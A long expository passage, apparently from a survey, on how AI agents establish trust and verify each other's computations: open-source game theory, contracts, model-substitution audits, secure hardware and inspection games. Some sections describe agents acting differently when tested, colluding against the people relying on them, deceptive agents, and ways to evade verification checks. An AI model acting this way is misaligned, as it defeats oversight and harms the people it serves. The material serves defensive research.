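Two copy-checkers are in equilibrium, because a side that submits any other program gets at most 1 instead of 2. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

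The copy-checker fails if the programs' texts differ at all. If the supplier's programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect and each side gets 1, even though the two programs follow the same rule. The buyer and the supplier would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

The simulator responds to what the other program does, so the wording of the code doesn't matter. It needs the 5% chance of immediate cooperation because two simulators would otherwise simulate each other forever. With that chance, a pair of simulators runs through 19 nested simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the one above it sees this and cooperates too, and so on up to the real pair. A program that cooperates with probability p against a simulator earns

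1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which is highest at p = 1 as long as ε is below one half. A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the simulations longer.

Simulation is harder in larger groups. In a game with three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. Each simulated program does the same, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, from which each program can work out how many levels of simulation remain. They also proved that simulation without shared random numbers can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

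### Simulations inside simulations

The two agents could also watch a simulation of themselves together. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that runs copies of both agents, shows the real agents what the copies did, and then lets the real agents choose. A single simulation doesn't help, because agents that have watched one know that they are real and that nobody will react to their choice, so they defect.

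The researchers therefore gave the simulated agents the same device, with a small chance, such as 1%, that it won't run another simulation. An agent that has watched several simulations can't tell whether it is real or part of a simulation that someone else is watching. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. With the payoffs above, an agent that defects has a 1% chance of being real and gaining 1. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and its real counterpart loses 1, so defecting lowers the agent's expected payoff.

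Kovarik and colleagues proved that this setting is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, so it allows the same unfair outcomes. For example, one agent could threaten to defect unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

### Proofs about the other program

A program could also try to prove how the other will act. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two such programs. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will defect against it. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

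If the length limit is high enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, even though DUPOCs are suspicious and CUPODs are trusting. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

The explanation comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let S be the sentence "If the programs can prove S, they will cooperate." Suppose they can prove S. Then they can prove that they will cooperate, and DUPOC's code makes it cooperate once it has such a proof, so S is true. This reasoning is a proof of S that the programs can find, so they cooperate. The same argument gives two CUPODs a proof that they will defect.

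Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. A buyer's agent that trusts others unless it can prove they will cheat should therefore change its rule before publishing its code. Critch and colleagues give similar advice to institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings.

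The two sides can use different methods. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a program that simulates its opponent and a program that looks for a proof of cooperation also form a cooperative equilibrium.

### Language models as readers of code

For years, programs were poor at understanding other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

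Language models do much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Newer models may do better, but none of these strategies was written to fool a reader, and the test covered only one very simple partner. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

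The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive tried more exploits and feints, but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Being able to read the opponent's code was not enough to favour honest agents in a simulation where successful types spread. Either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a second game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their own payoff displaced both.

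Glass replaced code with short documents in plain language. Claude Opus 4.6 read two players' documents and decided whether the first player, following its own document, would share a sum of money with the second or keep it. The best of nine strategies was to share with exactly those players that would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always keeping the money came last. A player could lose a lot if others misread its document, because missing one share cost it about five times as much as giving one. The experiment didn't test whether players would follow their own documents, because the model applied each document as written.

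Glass also points out a weakness of conditional cooperation. In the payoff table, a program that always cooperates earns 2 against simulators, just as a simulator does. Designers can therefore drop the simulation to save computation, and once enough of them have done so, defectors can exploit their programs.

### What access to the code leaves open

Most agents that a buyer's agent meets will run on neural networks, whose code consists mainly of numbers learned in training. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of such a network may be difficult or impossible. The supplier's agent could instead hand the decision to a short program, as the agents did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. The buyer would then have to understand only that program, but would still need evidence that the supplier will run it. Secure hardware can sign a statement of which software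 it is running.

Running a copy of the agent avoids the problem of interpretation, but the buyer needs more than the network, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. Kovarik and colleagues assume that the agent can't tell a simulation from reality, and they acknowledge that this assumption can be a problem. If the supplier's agent recognises a test, it can run the full program during the test and take the shortcut in the factory.

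Duclaux and colleagues analysed programs that receive only partial information about each other. If both sides can change what their program does without changing what the other side observes, and neither randomises its choice of program, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides then defect. Test results can therefore support cooperation only if the program can't tell tests from real use.

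Openness can also hurt an honest agent, because a supplier can test its arguments on a copy of the agent before presenting them. Openness between agents can harm third parties too. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation, which they treat as a warning, because two agents that are supposed to check each other could cooperate against the person relying on them. A judge in a debate may therefore want to prevent the debaters from reading each other's code. Agents may cooperate even without seeing each other's code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that a score for how similar another agent is can be enough to induce language models to cooperate.

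### Contracts that enforce themselves

If the buyer's agent can't predict the supplier's agent, it can try to reduce what the supplier gains from breaking its promise. Suppose both sides sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 1.5 instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Each side therefore does better by cooperating, whatever it expects the other to do.

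In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation, such as mediators. A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it, using a published rule that depends on which agents have delegated. The researchers told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents proposed and voted on both the contracts and the mediators' rules. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

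| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, two versions | 0.32 and 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, every mechanism except the weaker form of reputation can support full cooperation to the same standard, so the large differences in results come from how the models played. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best option but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts and earned only 0.56 in the mixed population. The experiment used small games with known payoffs and enforcement that never failed, whereas a real contract needs someone to find out what each side did and to move the money.

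One solution is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until a condition is met. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes how a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can play this role. In its example, one agent deposits payment for a computation, the other submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays. This works when a program can check the result. A smart contract can't judge the quality of a report on its own, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests using an AI judge, though the supplier's agent could try to mislead it.

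Escrow makes breaking a promise expensive, but a supplier that gains enough elsewhere may break it anyway. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes blocking forbidden actions instead. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only access to the outside world. The agent must submit a formal proof that each action complies with the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

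In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The hotel is then rated 5, and requesting the rating again returns the same 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the bribe or the fraudulent email, because no valid proof exists for either action. Once the agent proves that it has booked the trip and that the visa has been granted, the Airlock releases €300 from escrow without asking the family. If the agent hasn't finished after 30 days, the family gets the escrow money back.

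Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's terms hold even if the agent is hostile, provided that the proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly and the description of what each tool does is accurate. The guarantee also depends on the contract expressing what the parties want. The hotel ratings come from a language model that reads photos and reviews, so a hotel with fake reviews could get an 8. The Airlock can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act, so if the supplier's agent never runs the defect-prediction program, the buyer can recover its money but won't have a prediction.

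### Inspecting a secret and forgetting it

Some claims are hard to support without giving away the thing for sale. Suppose the supplier offers to sell the recipe for a heat treatment that makes parts stronger. The buyer's agent wants to see the recipe before paying, but once it has seen it, it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. A confidentiality agreement helps only if the supplier can detect a breach and afford to go to court.

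*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how an AI agent could solve this by committing to forget. The buyer's agent would run inside secure hardware, read the recipe and decide whether to buy it. If it buys, the supplier gets the money and the agent keeps the recipe. If it refuses, the hardware deletes what the agent learned. Before the sale or deletion, the supplier has to limit what the agent can send out, since an agent that may name any price could hide part of the recipe in the price's digits. The paper also notes that researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use.

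An agent that has been told to forget information can still reveal it and act on it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that asking agents "what were you told to forget?" recovered the information in 87% to 100% of cases. The information also kept influencing decisions without appearing in the answers. In one test, agents chose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. Agents told to forget the objection still avoided that provider every time, compared with 32% of the time after a complete reset. A method called selective replay matched the reset without restarting the agent. Deleting the recipe from the memory of the buyer's agent therefore has to include deleting every note and conclusion that the agent drew from it.

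## Verifying a computation another agent ran

Suppose the deal went through, and the supplier's agent has delivered its first defect prediction. The agreed program is built around an open language model, whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. The model reads the factory's sensor data and writes a report on likely defects. The buyer's agent sees only the report. The supplier could have saved money by running a smaller model or by storing the parameters with fewer digits (quantization). It could also have secretly added an instruction to the prompt, or written the report without running any model.

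An agent can run a computation incorrectly without being dishonest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes two cases. When Moonshot AI compared companies that serve its Kimi K2 model, it found that for some of them, the model's tool use matched the reference version's only 61–72%. Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its own service had made answers worse for weeks before anyone found it.

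### Running the model again

The buyer's agent can run the agreed model on the agreed data and compare the results. To save computing power, it can do this for a random sample of reports. If the supplier cheats on a share α of its reports, and a check exposes a false report with probability d, the supplier escapes N checks with probability

(1 − αd)ᴺ.

If a supplier cheats on 10% of its reports and checking a report always reveals cheating, a buyer that checks 29 reports at random has a more than 95% chance of catching the supplier, however many reports there are in total. But if the supplier cheats on one report in a thousand, 29 checks will miss the cheating about 97% of the time. A buyer that is about to risk a lot on one report should therefore check that report.

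The two results will rarely be identical, even if the supplier is honest, because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. A processor that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since it rounds 100.4 down, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models split long sums into parts, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of GPU and on how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change one word, and then the rest of the text diverges. A Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when it was sent the same prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025).

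Karvonen and colleagues found a way to tell rounding errors from cheating. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. If the buyer and the supplier start from the same random seed, they add the same noise. The buyer's agent can feed the finished report into its own copy of the model and see which token that copy would have picked at each point. This check is often three to five times as fast as writing the report.

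Suppose at one point the buyer's copy scores "crack" at 8.31 and "flaw" at 8.30. If the report has "flaw" there, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it has "none", which scored 5.20, the gap is 3.11, and rounding is a much less likely explanation. Honestly run copies picked the same token more than 98% of the time. A single token is weak evidence, so the method averages the gaps over many tokens.

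With false alarms held to 1%, the method could distinguish a model stored with 4-bit numbers from the agreed 16-bit version almost perfectly after about 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing only the model's working memory with 8-bit numbers. In one model, the basic version of the test couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, but it could when the buyer and supplier used the same hardware and software.

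*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's internal values instead of its words. Every 32 tokens, the supplier's software records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which rounding disturbs least, and compresses them into 258 bytes. The buyer's agent recomputes these values and compares them. In the experiments, this method detected every change of model, every switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and every altered prompt, including one that told the model to always praise tacos, with no false alarms. However, the researchers chose the thresholds after examining errors from the same experiments, so the method may make some mistakes on new models and machines. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs was also small.

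A larger gap is that this kind of fingerprint shows that the agreed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. The supplier could write "no defects expected" by hand, run the agreed model on that sentence and send a valid fingerprint. The seed check would catch this, because the model would have generated different words. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods when the stakes are high. Their own fingerprint detected 4-bit models from as few as two tokens.

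Both methods require the model's parameters, and the seed check also requires the supplier to share its seeds and its procedure for picking tokens. Without seeds, the buyer can ask for reports generated with randomness switched off, so the model should always pick the top-scoring token. But a dishonest supplier could recognise these requests and run the agreed model only for them.

### Models that the buyer can't see

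Many companies keep their best models secret, so the buyer has no copy to run. The supplier can still publish a hash of its model, which is a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a hash to audit a secret model. With each answer, the supplier also sends a hash of the scores from which it picked its tokens. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals itself after receiving an answer and demands a proof of how far those scores are from what the model behind the published hash would give at full precision.

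The supplier has to send the hash with the answer, before the auditor asks anything, so that it can't adapt to the audit. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers one such adaptation, in which a supplier gives its users a cheap model and answers the auditor's later questions with the genuine one.

Guo and colleagues set their threshold so strictly that they expect fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 honest answers. A single audit then caught a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time, but caught the use of 8-bit numbers only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. Even at a 1% detection rate, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection if the supplier cheats on a tenth of its answers. The researchers would reject a supplier only if more than three of its answers were flagged in a day, so with 3,000 audits a day they would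 reject this one on about one day in three, and almost certainly at least once in a month.

The researchers estimated the false-alarm rate with a statistical model because they tested only thousands of answers and saw no false alarms. The scheme slowed the service by at most 1%, but proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it. The prototype produced its proofs inside secure hardware, although the design also allows purely cryptographic proofs.

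If a model provider won't cooperate, a buyer can only study the text it gets back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares a provider's one-token answers to everyday questions with answers from a trusted copy of the model, using at most a few hundred tokens per audit. It varies the questions because a provider could recognise published ones and send them to the genuine model. A more determined provider could try to imitate the genuine model's pattern of answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) acknowledges that methods in which the provider participates give stronger guarantees than this kind of audit.

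### Two providers and a referee

If the buyer's agent lacks the computing power to run the model even once, it can hire a second provider to do the same job. If the two results differ, the agent has to find out which is wrong. In a debate about a sum, the judge could keep halving the disputed stretch until a single addition was left. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) showed how to do this for any program, and the approach is called refereed delegation.

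A program's state includes everything in its memory, so the two providers compare hashes of it. For a program with a million steps, they need about 20 rounds of halving the disputed range to find a step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee obtains the agreed state, checks it against the hash and runs that step. The buyer gets the correct result as long as one of the two providers is honest, even if the buyer doesn't know which.

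A neural network's memory can take up many gigabytes, and a single step of training may be too much for the referee. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) therefore searches in two stages. The first finds the training step where the providers diverged, and the second finds the operation within that step, such as one multiplication of two tables of numbers. The referee then needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Each provider saves its state at regular points and sends all the hashes at once, instead of the search proceeding by halving. With 20 such points at each level of the search, a provider has to repeat less than 6% of the training in a dispute.

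The search works only if two honest providers get exactly the same numbers. Arun and colleagues wrote software that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. With this software, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer to run, and smaller Llama and DistilBERT models took between 58% and 218% longer. Having two providers run the 8-billion-parameter model this way would use about four times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. The software also handled only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while many providers use lower precision and spread a model over several GPUs.

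*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tolerates small numerical differences between runs instead of removing them. One provider runs the model, posts a deposit and publishes hashes of the input, the result and the model. The result becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a fixed time, so an undisputed result needs no second run. The protocol added a 0.3% delay for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A challenger has to run the model too. If its numbers differ from the provider's by more than the tolerance, the protocol narrows the dispute to one operation by halving the disputed part of the computation 13 times.

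An attacker could try to alter a model's output by making many small, calculated changes that each stay within the tolerance. In tests of this attack with tolerances measured on four types of GPU, no attempt succeeded and no honest run led to a dispute. With looser tolerances, derived from the largest possible rounding errors, up to 12.6% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. The measured tolerances are therefore safer, but applying them requires a committee with an honest majority to rerun the disputed operation and vote.

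The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. Let C be the cost of an honest run and C′ the cost of running a cheaper model. If d is the probability that a cheat loses its deposit and e is the probability that an honest provider loses it by mistake, cheating doesn't pay when the deposit exceeds

(C − C′)/(d − e).

If an honest run costs 10, a cheaper one costs 4, and a cheat has a 5% chance of being exposed, the deposit must be above 120 to make cheating unprofitable. If one honest run in a hundred also loses its deposit, the threshold rises to 150. This calculation counts only the savings on computing. A supplier that uses a false prediction to sell a bad batch gains more than that, so the buyer should ask for a correspondingly larger deposit. Challengers earn nothing while everyone is honest, so Yao and colleagues add random audits, which users pay for through a fee.

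### Cryptographic proofs of execution

With a cryptographic proof, the buyer's agent needs neither a second provider nor its own run of the model. The supplier's agent first turns the computation into equations. Suppose one step of the program multiplies a sensor reading x by a parameter w, adds b and raises a flag if the result is zero or more. The agent records each intermediate value and has to show that

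m = w × x and z = m + b.

Proving a comparison takes more equations. To show that z is a whole number from 0 to 15, the agent writes it in binary as z = d₀ + 2d₁ + 4d₂ + 8d₃ and shows that d(d − 1) = 0 for each digit d. That equation holds only if d is 0 or 1, so z can't be negative.

A language model generates too many such values for the buyer to check one by one, so the supplier's agent encodes them as a polynomial. It then publishes a short commitment, similar to a hash, that prevents it from changing the polynomial later. As in an interactive proof, the buyer's agent can then detect a false value by testing a few random points. In many systems, the supplier's agent computes these points from the commitment, so the two agents don't need to send messages back and forth. In practice, the supplier's agent can't steer this process towards points that would hide a false value. The result is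 a succinct proof, which is much shorter than the computation and much faster to check. It can also be zero-knowledge, which keeps the model secret.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 388 seconds, but the proof was 183 kilobytes long and took 2.4 seconds to check. The paper also proposes a much faster method, in which the supplier publishes a hash that covers all of the model's internal values and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Computing the hash took 5.8 milliseconds. This method gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof because the buyer sees only a small part of the computation.

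Some parts of a language model's computation are much harder to prove than others. Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations, but softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions, uses exponentials. Systems usually prove such a function by showing that each result appears in a table of allowed values. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which develops proofs about training, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for models with slightly over a billion parameters. Proving time grew more slowly than model size, rising from 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens as models grew from 0.125 billion to 13 billion parameters.

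The overhead of proving a computation has fallen a great deal. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues wrote that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) collects proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token from published systems. Only two of those systems have published times for an ordinary run, and they were 10 to 1,000 times slower with a proof. In *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a proof for a toy model with 250,000 parameters took 14 seconds on a laptop, compared with a reported 237 seconds for an older tool.

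*Sable* (2026) reports some of the lowest proving times. For a model with 32 billion parameters, they work out at about 15 to 25 milliseconds per token, so a report of 1,000 tokens would take 15 to 25 seconds to prove. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM takes, although part of the gain comes from a faster GPU. Unlike zkLLM, which hides the parameters, *Sable* isn't zero-knowledge. FlashProve, another 2026 system, is zero-knowledge and takes a similar time per parameter and token if we count only the parameters that the model uses for each token.

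At the rate *Sable* gives for zkLLM, proving a 2,048-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes. Older estimates can make these proofs look much less practical. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM would need about 23 days for 2,000 tokens from a model of that size. They counted a full pass through the model for every token, but one pass can cover the whole text.

Many of these systems also require the model to use whole numbers, because their equations can't easily express the rounding that GPUs do. The proof then applies to a slightly different model from the one providers normally run. *Sable* avoids this by specifying every rounding step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes proofs for language models as early-stage infrastructure that can't simply replace ordinary high-volume services. A half-minute wait would hardly matter for one defect report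 per batch, though.

### Signed statements from secure hardware

Secure hardware adds much less overhead, but the buyer has to trust the company that made it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operating system can't read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running.

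The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. When the supplier starts the program, the chip computes a hash of the software. The buyer's agent sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. This signed statement is called an attestation, and the random number shows that it is new. The buyer's agent then checks the signature, traces the certificate to the manufacturer and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. To link the defect report to the attestation, the program can create a key pair inside the enclave, include the public key in the attestation and sign the report with the private key.

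A large model runs mostly on a GPU, so the chain of attestations has to include the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the processor and the GPU each produce an attestation and encrypt the connection between them. The GPU releases the keys for that connection only after the chain has passed its checks.

Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the overhead comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU and from delays in starting each operation. The H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, but the next generation encrypts both.

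This arrangement requires the buyer to trust the manufacturer instead of the supplier. NVIDIA has published little about how its system works, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) warns that this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the system can withstand attacks. A supplier that owns the machine can watch for secrets that leak through timing and memory use, and can also open the machine and probe the connections between its chips. If it extracted the signing key, it could forge an attestation for any program. The buyer would be safer if the program ran in the data centre of a third party with no stake in the sale.

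The attestation describes the software at the time the chip loaded it, so somebody could have used a bug to take control of the program later. It is also only useful if the buyer knows what the program with that hash does.

Secure hardware can also let a buyer check a sample of the computation without seeing the model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the supplier records the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers. The buyer picks a block and recomputes it inside an enclave. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* puts the overhead of this method at 14–83%.

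### Records of an agent's whole run

Besides running a model, the supplier's agent fetches the sensor data, calls other programs, perhaps discards a failed attempt, and sends the report. To check all these steps, the buyer's agent needs a record that the supplier can't change afterwards.

Such records usually consist of hash chains or trees. In a chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The supplier could still recompute the later hashes to hide the change, unless somebody else has a copy of one. A tree combines the hashes in pairs until one is left at the top, which makes it quick to prove that the record contains a particular entry. *Right to History* (2026) applies this method to the actions of AI agents and cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes. *NovaFabric* (2026)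 signs the record of a complete agent session, adds a timestamp from a trusted service and enters it in such a tree, so the supplier can't backdate a record made up after a complaint.

A record that nobody has tampered with can still omit an action the agent never entered. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) give only one component the credentials to act on outside systems. The agent has to act through that component, which can therefore record everything the agent does. Their system issues a certificate if the contract authorised each step, nobody has altered the history, and a checker can reconstruct the run from stored data. If the supplier's agent had a second set of credentials that the buyer didn't know about, the record would be incomplete.

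In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), the results of such checks determine what an agent may do next. If an action depends on a calculation, such as the dose of a medicine, the agent has to run approved code and submit an attestation or a cryptographic proof. Each successful action produces a signed receipt, which can be required for a later action. Similarly, the buyer's agent could release payment only after receiving a receipt showing that the agreed model was run on the agreed file.

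### Correct runs on false data

The methods differ in what they cost and in whom the buyer has to trust.

| Method | What the buyer relies on | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sample | A copy of the model, shared seeds and unpredictable checks | One pass through the model per checked report | Rare cheating, and changes no larger than rounding errors |
| Refereed delegation | One honest provider, or an honest challenger and sometimes an honest committee | About four ordinary runs with exact arithmetic, or 0.3% extra delay if nobody challenges | Providers that collude |
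| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography and a correct translation into equations | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times an ordinary run | Differences between the proven model and the one in normal use |
| Secure hardware | The manufacturer and an intact chip | About 20% extra on an H100 | A stolen key, or a program that somebody took over after it started |

None of these methods shows that the sensor readings are real. If the supplier's agent feeds the agreed model last month's readings from a good batch, the buyer's own run will match, two honest providers will agree, the proof will be valid and the chip will sign the correct hash. The supplier could have its sensors sign each reading as they take it, which would prevent later changes to the file, but the supplier could still attach a sensor to the wrong machine.

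Even a perfect proof that the model ran correctly is weak evidence that a batch is good if the model often predicts "no defects" for bad batches too. And if the supplier chooses the random seed, it can run the model several times and prove only the run whose result it likes. The buyer's agent should choose the seed, after the supplier's agent has sent a hash of the sensor data.

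## Auditing conduct, records and reputations

Somebody has to go and look to find out whether the sensor readings are real. Checking everything is usually too expensive, so the buyer's agent has to decide what to check and how to use what other buyers have seen.

### Sampling and fines

Suppose 5% of the parts in a batch are bad. By the same calculation as for the supplier's reports, n random checks all miss the bad parts with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 checks find at least one bad part with 95% probability. Rarer defects need more checks. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of bad parts, or about 300 if 1% are bad.

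The buyer may be able to act on fewer checks. If every batch is either free of defects or 5% bad, a clean sample of n parts has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95ⁿ in favor of a sound batch. In the earlier example, seven in ten batches were sound and the buyer needed a ratio of about 3.9. 27 clean checks are enough to reach that, and after 59 the probability that the batch is sound is 0.98. All of this assumes that the supplier can't influence which parts the buyer picks.

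The buyer can also deter cheating without catching most of it. Let p be the probability of an audit that would expose cheating, g the supplier's gain if it gets away with it, and F the fine if it doesn't. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − p)g ≤ pF.

With p = 0.1 and g = 100, the left side is 90, so the fine must be at least 900. If an audit exposes only half of all cheating, the effective p is 0.05 and the fine must be at least 1,900. A fine only deters a supplier that can pay it. If the supplier can lose at most 300, the buyer has to audit a quarter of its deliveries, assuming audits expose all cheating.

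### Auditors that cannot commit

The buyer also has to be willing to carry out the audits. Suppose an audit costs the buyer 10, undetected cheating costs it 200, and a supplier caught cheating pays a fine of 900 to a third party. The table lists the buyer's payoff and then the supplier's, relative to an honest deal without an audit.

| | Supplier is honest | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer audits | −10, 0 | −10, −900 |
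| Buyer doesn't audit | 0, 0 | −200, 100 |

As in the bluffing game described earlier, checking is not worthwhile when cheating is rare, and cheating then becomes safe. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* how to find this equilibrium using the fact that a player who mixes two actions must expect the same payoff from each. The supplier is indifferent when the buyer audits 10% of the time, and the buyer is indifferent when the supplier cheats 5% of the time, because 0.05 × 200 = 10.

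How often the supplier cheats depends only on the buyer's payoffs. Raising the fine to 1,900 would halve the rate of audits and leave cheating at 5%. Cutting the cost of an audit from 10 to 2 would lower cheating to 1%. If the fine of 900 went to the buyer, cheating would also fall to about 1%, but the buyer would then gain from false accusations. With more players, higher fines can increase wrongdoing. Spengler (2014) modelled an inspector facing a client and an official who might collude, and found that higher penalties on corrupt clients made corruption more likely in equilibrium.

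Rasmusen points out that this kind of equilibrium is fragile, because an indifferent player has no reason to stick to exactly the right probability. One answer is to read the 5% as the share of suppliers that always cheat.

The buyer does much better if it can commit to auditing. In the equilibrium above, it loses 10 per deal on average, whether it audits or not. If it commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of deliveries, the supplier has no reason to cheat, and the buyer spends only about 1 per deal. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe it as a natural fit for inspection problems. An agent could commit by basing each audit decision on a random number published after the delivery, so that anyone could see whether it had skipped an audit.

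*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses how an inspector should time a fixed number of visits when the inspectee can count them. Suppose the buyer can make one visit during three deliveries, the supplier plans to cheat once, and the fine equals the gain from cheating. The buyer should visit the first delivery with probability 1/4. If it didn't, it should visit the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise it should visit the third. The supplier still gains, on average, half of what it would gain from undetected cheating, partly because it can cheat freely after the visit. The buyer can reduce this advantage by auditing stored records, since the supplier may not notice these checks and so can't count how many are left.

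### Paying to see the books

An audit can also depend on what the other agent reports. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements where only one side knows the outcome unless someone pays to verify it.

Say the buyer lends the supplier 30 for a machine that will earn anything from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. Only the supplier sees the earnings, and an audit costs the buyer 5. If the contract gave the buyer a share of the earnings without any audits, the supplier would report earning nothing. Instead, they agree that the supplier will pay a fixed 40. If it says it can't, the buyer will audit it and take whatever it has earned. A supplier that has earned more than 40 then gains nothing by lying. The buyer audits 40% of the time. On average, it receives 32 and spends 2 on audits, so it gets its 30 back.

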